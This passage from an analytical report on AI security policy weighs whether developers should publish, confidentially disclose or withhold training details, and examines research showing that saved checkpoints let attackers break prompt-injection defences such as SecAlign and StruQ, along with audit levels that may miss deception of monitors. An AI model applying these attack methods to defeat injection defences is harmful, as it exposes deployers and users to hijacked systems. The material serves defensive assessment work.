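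How long a stolen secret or a working attack text stays useful also matters. In one of ENISA's examples, the owner of a lost card reports it and the issuer deactivates the keys within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. But if the card contains keys for the whole system, even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile. A company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to block an attack text once it learns of it. It can't do that for copies that people have downloaded, so attackers have reason to spend longer searching for weaknesses in those models.

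### Attackers change while certificates last

A description of likely attackers can go out of date before the product does if somebody publishes the recipe, releases a better search method or sells a service that writes injections. Attackers can also buy more help than before. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that AI models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when testers gave them larger computing budgets, so earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what an attacker could do with a model's help.

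Smartcard evaluators have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. ENISA expects to revise its equipment ratings as computing power grows and tools become cheaper, and it notes that banks and other issuers normally replace a generation of cards after three to five years. As first adopted, Article 44 of the AI Act allowed a notified body's certificate to last up to four years for systems listed in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products, while a system assessed under internal control gets no certificate that could expire.

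One remedy is a certificate that names the attacker it assumes and lapses after a year unless somebody repeats the tests with current methods. This would cost more, and the expense would be hardest on small companies. Certifiers could also reopen the assessment when circumstances change. Common Criteria has a rule of this kind for products that include a component certified earlier. Evaluators needn't re-examine weaknesses that were public when the component was certified unless, for example, a new technology has made them much easier to exploit. An AI scheme could also treat the publication of a recipe or a working attack as a reason to reassess.

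Under Zhang's proposal for audits, assessments would have no expiry dates. An independent body would check the attacker profiles whenever a developer changed them in its safety policy, and the tests whenever the developer released a frontier model. Zhang argues that this would keep practice from drifting away from what the developer had documented. But attackers can improve without a new release or change of policy. A model that people downloaded two years ago would keep its original assessment, even if a beginner could now carry out in an afternoon an attack that once took an expert a month.

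### Who decides which attacker to expect

Developers have a financial interest in expecting weak attackers, because a weak attacker makes a test cheaper and easier to pass. Even an honest team that has spent a year on a defence may believe that nobody will try very hard to break it. The vague descriptions in Zhang's survey make it hard for an outsider to object, though they don't prove that companies chose them for convenience. Grosse and colleagues found no measurable relationship between practitioners' knowledge of security and how much access their systems gave outsiders. They concluded that making AI systems more secure would require regulation.

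The regulator could define the attacker itself, for example by publishing one profile for hiring systems and another for border control. Each would specify the attacker's skills, money, time, number of attempts and knowledge of the training. The profile would be a minimum, so providers could still test against stronger attackers. The smartcard scheme already takes some of the judgement away from developers. Developers can challenge an evaluator's rating before certification, but the certification body decides if the parties can't agree.

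Zhang suggests a lighter measure, a public registry where developers record their attacker profiles before they know the results. Medical researchers register their plans for a similar reason, to prevent them from changing their research question to fit the results. A registry would stop a developer from weakening the attacker after a bad result, but not from choosing a weak one at the start.

Another option is to define attackers by their position rather than forecast who will attack. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) do this in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, which covers somebody who can influence the software supply chain, somebody who can send requests to the model, and an insider with authorised access to data. They assume that the attacker can keep trying, and they use evidence such as configuration files and security scans to work out which attacks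 are feasible. This leaves the developer less room to argue that nobody would bother to attack. But the framework doesn't model attackers who adapt their strategy, and it restricts the outsider who sends requests to black-box access. It would therefore miss somebody who uses the recipe to find a better text and then sends it through the ordinary interface.

A regulator would also have to decide how much weight to give rare attackers who could do great harm. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. A regulator who profiled the typical plotter would therefore assume a very small budget. But the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 by the same measure, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Although these were not attacks on AI models, they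 show why the most common attacker may be a poor guide when a single success could kill many people. The most common attacker is a more reasonable starting point for a hiring system, because one doctored CV does much less harm.

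## The case for publishing training details and the case for restricting them

An assessor choosing a realistic attacker has to estimate what attackers know about a model's training, which depends partly on what the developer discloses. A developer can publish the training recipe, show it only to assessors and regulators, or withhold nearly all of it. Supporters of these policies disagree about security as much as about money. Those who publish expect outsiders to find faults the assessor missed, while those who withhold expect attackers to benefit first.

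### Publishing the recipe

Apertus, a family of language models from a project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, shows how far publication can go. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the release of the models' parameters, data, code and training recipes, the charter of values that guided their behaviour, and a checkpoint for each main stage of fine-tuning. For the smaller model, people can download the base version, the versions after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training, and the final model. Someone trying the kind of attack that broke SecAlign would have several starting points without having to steal or recreate anything.

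Xu and colleagues want readers to be able to trace every claim in their report to something they can inspect. They also want researchers to examine the training process, and companies to run the models without depending on a few large providers.

The security argument for publishing is that an assessor has limited staff and a few weeks, while the public includes specialists the assessor would never have thought to hire. For example, SecAlign's inventors published the method, so Yang and colleagues could repeat the training on open models and discover that the defence was much weaker than it looked, without any assessor having to think of the attack or ask for permission to try it.

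Publishing training details also lets outsiders check whether a good test result is misleading. *Instella* (2025) argues that withholding training data makes contamination hard to audit. Contamination occurs when test material is in the training data, so the model scores well on questions it has already seen. A security test has the same problem if the developer trained its defence on the attacks it later used as the test. If the training data is public, anyone can search it for those attacks.

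*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, is more directly concerned with security. It explains that the team wanted to study how to detect altered training data, which required fully training several models of different sizes. They released all the models, data and checkpoints, so other researchers can test detection methods without paying for the training again.

Publishing training details also helps buyers. Suppose a hiring company is choosing between two language models for reading CVs, and both suppliers report that prompt injections seldom work. One supplier has published its checkpoints, so the company knows that a business selling doctored CVs could use them, and can ask whether the supplier's test used them too. The other supplier has published nothing, so the company has to take its word about what attackers could know.

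However, this kind of scrutiny costs money. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small model on a budget of about $5,000, points out that a pipeline can be fully reproducible and still cost too much for small research groups to rerun. Most outsiders who could check a frontier model's recipe by repeating it are the developer's competitors. Reading the recipe, searching the data and attacking the checkpoints are much cheaper, so publishing can still expose faults in a model that nobody can afford to reproduce.

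Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than those whose developers release only the parameters. So at present, buyers who want the most capable model usually can't also insist on published training details. But not every question requires those details. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers researchers a framework for deciding when a closed model is enough and when they need a more open one. An assessor could make the same decision about each claim in a security report.

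### Telling assessors and regulators

The case for confidential disclosure is that the people judging a model can learn how the developer trained it without attackers learning too. In the most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They don't think publication alone is enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and it takes an expert to interpret them. Public reports also seldom give the exact conditions of a test, or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

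Readers can use the four proposed AI Assurance Levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the access given at the level before it. The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access to the models | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several checkpoints or variants, with safety filters on or off | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
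| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and subsets of the data | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, with the training data and detailed logs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Inspection of data, parameters and deployment, backed by tamper-evident logs | Methods of evasion that the designers have never met |

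Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should undergo at least a level 1 audit, and the leading few should soon aim for level 2. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible without further research.

In a test of SecAlign, an auditor with level 1 access could send the same planted instruction to several checkpoints and see when the model began to resist it. But the attack that broke the defence used the checkpoints' parameters, which queries don't reveal. At level 2, the auditor could reproduce a sample of the developer's own tests, including a checkpoint attack if the developer had run one. Only level 3 clearly entitles the auditor to the parameters of every model, which would allow the auditor to run the attack even if the developer hadn't thought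 of it.

The proposal also includes ways to reduce leaks. Auditors could work at the company's premises or on monitored devices, and each could see only part of the material. Companies planning a merger similarly use "clean teams", who see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Auditors who mishandled information would face legal and professional penalties. The same arrangements should stop the company from watching the tests, since it might otherwise train the model to pass them.

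Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An auditor who asked for checkpoints and didn't get them would therefore report that the claim of robustness was unsupported. Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. One such condition could be that the training recipe stays secret.

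Under confidential disclosure, the public still has to trust the auditor. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over the auditor even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor will want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend finding other ways to pay for audits and would require outside payment at level 3. An honest, well-funded auditor may still not think of an attack that a stranger would have tried.

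### Checking a model without seeing it

Developers and users of a model can disclose some facts about it without revealing the model itself. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, examines a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had declared.

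The proposed solution runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. The chip can also produce a signed record of the software loaded there, a procedure called remote attestation. The records use hashes, short strings calculated from a file that in practice change if anybody alters the file. Suppose an applicant submits a PDF containing an order in white text to award the maximum score:

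1. The agency's system calculates a hash of the original file. It then strips out the hidden text, records what it found and calculates a second hash from the cleaned version.
2. The protected environment starts up. The chip measures the model, scoring rules, prompt template and other software, and signs the result. An outside verifier compares it with a list of approved hashes that the agency published when it adopted the policy.
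3. The model receives its instructions, the scoring rules and the cleaned proposal, and produces scores with reasons.
4. The environment signs a timestamped record before anything leaves it, and the system adds the record to a log that reveals later changes.
5. A human panel reads the proposal and the scores and makes the decision. If the applicant appeals, an independent board checks the signatures and hashes.

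The signed record contains hashes of the original proposal, the cleaned proposal, everything the model received and the model's output. It also contains the output itself, the measurement of the loaded software, the chip's signed report and the time. The board can confirm that the approved model scored the submitted proposal and that nobody changed the scores afterwards, without seeing the model's parameters.

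Bicakci stresses that this doesn't show that the scores were fair or the rules sensible. It also relies on the chip's manufacturer, and the agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved hashes itself. The secrecy may also protect less than the design suggests, because applicants receive score reports and can compare them over several rounds to work out what the model scores highly. Bicakci accepts this as a remaining risk.

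A developer could use the same equipment to prove that it had run a security test. Bicakci builds on earlier work on "attestable audits", which run safety tests in a protected environment so that outsiders can verify which model took which test. In that environment, a developer could use SecAlign's checkpoints to attack it, then release only the success rate and the hashes. A regulator would know that the success rate was genuine, but not whether the attack was strong or whether the checkpoints came from the model's training. Confirming their origin would require a verifiable record of the training, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at level 3.

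Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, would avoid the need to trust the chip. But Bicakci thinks they require far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one arrangement that uses protected hardware, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

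### Disclosing as little as possible

The strongest argument for minimal disclosure is that a developer can keep its training details private and still test its model against an attacker who knows them. It already has the checkpoints, so it can run the attack, repair the model and report the result. The assessor never receives the training details, so it can't leak them. On this view, a regulator should require a model to withstand certain attacks and let the developer work out how, much as carmakers must pass crash tests but don't have to publish their factory methods.

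OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding GPT-4's training method and data, in a report quoted in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The commercial reason is that a developer may spend heavily on failed experiments before it finds a recipe that works, and a competitor who reads the recipe benefits without paying for the failures. If everyone had to publish, companies would have less reason to do the experiments, including those that make models safer.

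Developers made similar arguments while the EU was drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. One unsigned paper on the second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, came from Microsoft. An entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the filer and shows that it sent the material to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

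Microsoft objected to describing "each step or stage" of training because the description could include trade secrets. It also warned more generally that overly detailed documentation could create information hazards by helping someone do harm. The draft Code would have required developers to give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with time, engineering support and computing budgets. Microsoft replied that developers already admitted selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny that don't depend on unrestricted access, such as independent research and rewards for people who report faults.

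The paper also argued that reporting can make models less safe by taking people's time away from safety work. Its example was a proposed duty to report every six months whether or not the risk had changed. It suggested instead reporting when a model's risk profile shifted significantly.

Trade associations raised similar concerns. SIIA, which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, warned the AI Office that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security vulnerabilities. ACT (2024), an association of app developers, asked for templates and for duties scaled to a small company's size. Twelve European digital associations still found the reporting duties in the third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

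These submissions concern drafts, and the final Code requires much less than Microsoft feared. Providers give a general description of the main training stages, and evaluators get access "as appropriate". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, seemed more open to the final text and mentioned its protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This suggests that at least some of the industry's opposition was to the level of detail and the terms of access, not to telling a regulator anything.

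The worry about leaks is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues accept that giving auditors deep access could expose valuable information to theft or sabotage, and that companies may worry about using the same auditors as their competitors. The cost argument is weaker against their proposal, which covers only frontier developers, than against any plan to extend such audits to a small hiring company, for which $300,000 might exceed the cost of building the product.

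If a developer disclosed little and never tried a checkpoint attack, nobody outside would know enough to ask why. Companies also have commercial reasons to present secrecy as a security measure. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises later work by Peter Swire, an American law professor, who treats the security and commercial motives separately. If a training recipe were worth millions to a competitor but almost nothing to an attacker, the developer might deserve trade secret protection but not credit for better security.

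### When disclosure helps security

Swire had earlier tried to explain why computer experts say that there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". In his 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, he asks how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four situations:

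| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Secrecy is easiest to justify in the military situation, and openness in the open-source one. Where disclosure helps both sides a lot, as in information sharing, it matters who receives the information. The model gives no way to measure either kind of help. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) observes that Swire ranks the factors as high or low without giving numbers.

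*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft, compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees it will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works poorly when attackers can strike repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, as chatbot users can. It works better for hidden cameras, because an intruder can pass one many times without learning that it exists.

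A training recipe could stay secret through thousands of attacks, because sending prompts to a model shows which prompts work but doesn't reveal the learning rate or the order of the training stages. However, an attacker wants a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and may find one by trial and error without learning the recipe. In that case, keeping the recipe secret adds little security.

In Swire's account, the value of disclosure also depends on how defenders are organised. Disclosure helps more when many separate users need to protect themselves and nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, which is the situation when thousands of companies have downloaded a model. It helps less when a central authority can impose a defence, as it can when a model runs only on its developer's servers. Apertus falls somewhere between the two, because people must accept a usage policy before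 downloading it, which gives Xu and colleagues a way to send them updates.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply similar reasoning to AI research that people might misuse. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

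Software flaws generally pass these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems. In 2003, a researcher discovered how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so publishing the discovery revealed to burglars a weakness that most building owners couldn't fix quickly.

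They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can update like software. This reason applies only partly to attacks on a model itself, because retraining a model is easier than changing how people use the telephone. But retraining is slower than writing a software patch, may leave other weaknesses in place, and doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

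Two of their warnings do apply directly. The first is that a developer shouldn't excuse publication by saying that somebody else will publish soon, because every developer could say the same. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. The second is that publishing a method can still do harm even if a foreign intelligence service could discover it on its own, because many less capable attackers could not.

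Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security. They deliberately leave out benefits such as scientific progress and public accountability, so a developer could accept their whole argument and still decide to publish.

### Four kinds of training detail

"Training details" covers items too different for a single disclosure rule. The two frameworks give roughly the following results for a language model with a defence like SecAlign's.

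| Item | Use to attackers | Use to defenders | Disclosure that seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of data sources | Low, except for poisoning | High | Publish, usually after collection ends |
| Training method | Moderate, and others may discover it | High | Publish, unless the commercial loss is serious |
| Hyperparameters | Low alone, higher with the data and method | High for an assessor repeating a stage | Give to assessors, and publish where the rest is public |
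| Checkpoint of a closed model | Potentially high | High for an assessor | Secure access for assessors |
| Checkpoint of an open model | Lower if similar versions are already public | High | Often publish |

Publishing a list of a model's training data sources could help someone poison the next model by showing which websites to tamper with, though it wouldn't tell a job applicant how to word a hidden instruction in a CV. The risk of poisoning is smaller if the developer publishes the list after it has finished collecting the data. Publication also lets defenders check the sources for contamination, and lets every company that used a poisoned source find out. The exact examples in a defensive training set are more sensitive, because gaps in them suggest which attacks the model wasn't trained to resist.

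A method of training a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions would be hard to keep secret for long, because employees change jobs and competitors may think of it independently. Publishing the method lets researchers test the whole class of defences, as Yang and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues did, but it also lets attackers design their attacks around it, so the method belongs in Swire's information-sharing situation. A developer that has just invented a better method has a strong commercial reason to hide it, but it can't expect the secret to protect the model for the whole life of a certificate.

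**Hyperparameters** are settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They are of little use alone, but someone who also has the data and method can use them to repeat a short fine-tuning stage and save their own checkpoints. A well-funded attacker could find workable settings by experiment, and one without computing power couldn't use them at all. Publication would therefore mostly help attackers who can afford one training run but not dozens. The settings matter most to an assessor when the developer has deleted its checkpoints and someone has to recreate them.

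Unlike a recipe, a checkpoint needs no further training before an attacker can use it. If the model is closed, a leak would probably give outsiders something they couldn't otherwise get. A copy saved before safety training may also answer harmful requests that the finished model would refuse, so people could misuse it even if they have no interest in attacking the finished model. Nobody can recall a checkpoint once people have downloaded it. An assessor could gain as much from a checkpoint as an attacker could, which favours giving assessors secure access over publishing it.

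The case for withholding intermediate checkpoints is weaker when the model is open, because attackers may already have close substitutes, like those Yang and colleagues built for SecAlign's checkpoints. Withholding them inconveniences honest researchers and may not delay a capable attacker much. The developer still has to consider versions without safety training separately, since those can cause harm on their own.

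### The facts in dispute

People who agree with all of this could still choose different policies, because they make different assumptions about several facts:

- **How much a training detail adds to what a persistent attacker can already do.** If it adds little, minimal disclosure loses most of its security argument and has to rely on the commercial one. The answer may differ between a recipe and a checkpoint.
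- **How many failures an assessor would miss without the same detail.** Confidential disclosure is worth its cost only if assessors who know the training find things that equally skilled assessors without that knowledge do not.
- **Whether outsiders look, and whether anyone acts on what they find.** Publication improves security only if somebody examines the recipe and the repair reaches the people using the model.
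- **How long recipes stay secret.** If former employees and competitors usually reveal or rediscover them within a year, a developer that withholds its recipe gains only a short delay.
- **How often assessors leak, and how often developers mislead them.** Frequent leaks would strengthen the case for letting developers test their own models. Frequent deception would strengthen the case for publication, or for audits at the levels that Brundage and colleagues don't yet consider feasible.

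## How much knowing the recipe helps an attacker

Keeping a training detail secret makes a model safer only if the detail would help an attacker. Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they attacked the same defended models with and without checkpoints. But checkpoints reveal far more than a paragraph about the training method, so the results don't directly measure how much a written recipe would help an attacker. Research on smaller disclosures, such as the name of the base model, is more scattered and often measures something else.

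### The checkpoint experiment

Yang and colleagues have revised their paper twice since May 2025. The third version, dated October 2026, tests 50 prompts in each main setting. The researchers used released code and data to add one of two defences, StruQ or SecAlign, to three open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. These have 8, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers then planted the order to print "Hacked" and searched for a short string of text that would make the model obey it.

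The ordinary attacker had the finished model's parameters and 500 search steps. The informed attacker had between 91 and 127 versions of the model, from the undefended one to the finished one. The informed attacker's search sometimes took more steps, so the researchers also repeated the ordinary attack with as many steps on each prompt as the informed attack had used.

| Defence | Model | Ordinary attack, 500 steps | Ordinary attack, equal steps | Attack with checkpoints |
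|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | Qwen | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| StruQ | Llama | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The highest success rate against SecAlign, 96%, was on Mistral, while the lowest for the ordinary attack, 6%, was on Llama, so comparing the two would be unfair. On Llama, when both attackers had equal steps, the ordinary attack succeeded 12% of the time and the attack using checkpoints succeeded 88% of the time. The 95% intervals, calculated by the Wilson method that Yang and colleagues use, are about 6% to 24% and 76% to 94%, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. With StruQ on Mistral, the ordinary attack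 already succeeded 90% of the time, so checkpoints could add little.

These intervals cover only variation between prompts, and retraining the defence might change the result. One baseline is also unclear, because the paper gives the 500-step attack's success rate against StruQ on Llama as 26% in its main results and 42% in its comparison with earlier work.

That comparison reveals another reason the defences had looked strong. An earlier evaluation had found that the ordinary attack succeeded 15% of the time against StruQ on Mistral, but Yang and colleagues got 88% when they repeated it. They found that the original code searched for attacks using one prompt format and tested them using another, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. In this case, running the ordinary test properly mattered much more than having the checkpoints.

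### Why the saved copies help

Yang and colleagues explain the advantage with a function $f(s;\theta)$, the logarithm of the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer the attacker wants when the attacker adds the text $s$. Defensive training changes $\theta$, which should reduce $f$. A search that starts on the finished model tends to stall with the probability of success close to zero. If training moves the best $s$ only slightly from one copy of the model to the next, a text that works on one copy is a good starting point for the search on the next.

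The researchers call this a heuristic. It assumes that the best text varies continuously with the parameters, which can't be strictly true, since an attacker has to change at least one word or word fragment at a time. But their measurements fit the general idea. Llama's defensive training produced 898 copies, and most of the search effort went into those saved between about the 10th and 50th steps, when training was changing the model quickly. Texts from those steps also drew the finished model's attention away from the user's request and towards the planted instruction.

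Starting the ordinary attack from a text that had already worked on a different prompt helped much less than the copies did. Against SecAlign's Llama model, it raised the success rate from 6% to 16%, so a leaked text gives an attacker some help with new prompts. The best of three improvements to the search method also reached 16%.

### Other instructions and other training

The advantage extends beyond the word "Hacked" and beyond one search method. On 20 prompts, each with a different planted instruction, success against SecAlign on Llama rose from 15% to 80%. On another set of 20, success with BEAST, a search method that doesn't use gradients, rose from 0% to 80%.

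The informed attacker's advantage was much smaller for a jailbreak. Yang and colleagues gave Llama safety training that included 2,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals, then tried to get harmful answers from it. The ordinary attack avoided a refusal 56% of the time and the informed attack 68%. A score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model answered was 0.34 for the ordinary attack and 0.50 for the informed one. The attacker could add only five word fragments, compared with 20 in the main experiment, and the ordinary attack already worked more than half the time. The result gives little reason to expect checkpoints to add 76 percentage points against every kind of safety training.

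The tests of reusable text are closer to what a business selling doctored CVs would need, because such a business can't see everything else the hiring system will read. The researchers searched for a single text using 10 prompts and tried it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama, the text found with checkpoints worked on 75% of the new prompts, while the text found by ordinary search worked on none, even when both searches ran for the same number of steps. On 500 prompts from a different collection, the informed attacker's success rate fell to 40% for Llama but stayed at 89% for Mistral and 79% for Qwen.

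### An attack on a model whose checkpoints were secret

Yang and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model whose checkpoints they didn't have. Meta made it by applying an updated defence, SecAlign++, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later version of the model in the main experiment. The researchers took the reusable text they had found on their own SecAlign model and tried it unchanged on Meta's. It worked on 63.9% of 198 prompts (95% interval 57% to 70%). Success rose to 78.3% when they ran a brief further search using the parameters of Meta's model.

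The reusable text from the ordinary search worked on none of the prompts, but it hadn't worked on the first model either, so the comparison is weak. The test shows that a working text can carry over to a related model, but not that a text found with checkpoints carries over better than an equally effective one found another way. Texts found on the Mistral and Qwen models failed completely against Meta's, so the attacker needed a model from the same family.

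The experiment comes closest to measuring the value of a written recipe when it attacks through a stand-in model. Someone who knows the method and has a similar base model can train a stand-in, save copies of it, and use them to look for a text to try on the real target. Here the stand-in had an older base model and an older defence, and the text still worked on most prompts. An attacker with the exact recipe could build a closer stand-in, which would probably work at least as well, but Yang and colleagues didn't test copies from one training run against the model produced by another run of the same recipe.

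### How many copies the attacker needs

The informed attack's success depended on how many copies of the model the attacker had. The researchers varied this number for SecAlign on Llama, choosing copies from the points in training when the model was changing most. Each set included the undefended and finished versions, and each test used 20 prompts.

| Copies | Attack success rate | Average search steps |
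|---|---|---|
| 898 (all of them) | 100% | 4,228 |
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

These rates are rough because the samples are small. For example, the set of 102 copies gave 100% here but 88% on the 50 prompts in the main experiment. With five copies, the attacker may have done no better than the ordinary attacker, because the confidence interval for 4 successes out of 20 is about 8% to 42%.

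An attacker with dozens of copies needed little computing. Each step took about three seconds on the researchers' hardware, so 2,033 steps would take about an hour and 40 minutes per prompt. In the main experiment, almost half of the successful attacks took fewer than 1,000 steps. A talented amateur could do that much computing, so the main obstacle is getting the copies.

Developers seem to publish too few checkpoints for such an attack. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that few open models come with checkpoints from each stage after pre-training. It describes OLMo, an open model family, as a notable exception because it can be downloaded at four stages. Four checkpoints spread across all of training would give an attacker much less detail than 64 from one defensive stage.

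But Yang and colleagues estimated the missing checkpoints by blending the parameters of the undefended and defended Llama models, so they needed none from the training itself. With 51 of these estimates, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts (interval 70% to 97%), after an average of 1,205 steps. Real checkpoints gave similar results.

For an open model with a public base, keeping the checkpoints from a short defensive stage secret may therefore protect almost nothing. Blending the starting and finished models might work less well after a longer or more complicated training history. SecAlign's training changes only a small set of added parameters, and a straight line between the two models may approximate that training better than it would approximate months of reinforcement learning. Blending also requires the finished model's parameters, which outsiders don't have when a company offers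 the model only through its own servers.

### The choice of comparison

The experiment compares the informed attacker with one who uses a standard search, but a developer has to worry about the best attacker who lacks the checkpoints. With $S(K)$ again the highest success rate possible with knowledge $K$, and $K'$ adding the checkpoints, their true value is

$$S(K') - S(K)$$

Each measured rate is only a lower bound, so the difference between two of them may be larger or smaller than the true difference. If the standard search is poor, the measured difference will exaggerate what checkpoints add.

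Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat Meta's version of SecAlign without any checkpoints. If a similar attack could do equally well against the original SecAlign, checkpoints would add almost nothing to the final success rate. They might still save the attacker a great deal of work, which would matter under a scheme that scores effort, such as Common Criteria. The attacks with and without checkpoints used different prompts and budgets, so their results don't show how much work checkpoints save.

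Yang and colleagues also tested only small models with short, separate stages of defensive training. A frontier developer may mix defensive examples into several stages and train on them for much longer. An attacker would then have many more copies to choose from, each with changes unrelated to the defence. It is hard to predict from the small models whether this would make the copies more or less useful.

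### From the method's name to the checkpoints

A training recipe consists of several pieces of information, and an attacker may know some without the others.

| The attacker knows | For SecAlign on Llama | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| The method | The developer used preference training against planted instructions | Choosing attacks that have beaten similar defences |
| The data | The pairs of good and bad answers | Finding kinds of instruction that the examples leave out |
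| The settings | The learning rate and number of passes | Building a closer stand-in |
| The base model | The developer started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Searching for attacks on the base model first |
| The checkpoints | Copies saved during the defensive training | Guiding a search on the finished model |

These kinds of knowledge aren't cumulative, since an attacker may recognise the base model but know nothing about the data. Checkpoints are the only kind with a direct comparison between attackers who differ mainly in their knowledge of one defence's training.

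An attacker can learn a lot from reading a defence's code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* tested this with AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, worked out hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Nasr and colleagues achieved a smaller gain against MELON, from 76% to 95%.

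These results overstate what an attacker would learn from a method's name, because code contains much more information than a name. MELON and DataSentinel also rely on hidden text that a reader can exploit once they understand it, whereas SecAlign's training code contains no such secret. For a trained defence, knowing the name may mainly help an attacker choose which existing attacks to try. Someone who knew that a hiring system used Meta-SecAlign-8B could start with a text that had worked on another SecAlign model.

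Seeing a defence's training examples could plausibly help an attacker. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, by Li, Yu and colleagues, finds that models trained on examples labelled harmless or malicious learn narrow patterns in those examples instead of learning to recognise harmful intent, so they systematically reject safe inputs. An attacker who could read the examples might spot the same patterns and write an instruction that avoids them. But the finding concerns honest users whose requests are wrongly refused, and the paper doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from seeing the data.

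*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) defines an attacker who has similar data to practise on and knows several parts of the recipe: the pre-trained model, the fine-tuning method, the instruction format and the number of training examples. But this attacker is trying to learn confidential facts about the training data, so even if knowing the recipe helped greatly, that wouldn't show that the same knowledge helps someone get past a defence.

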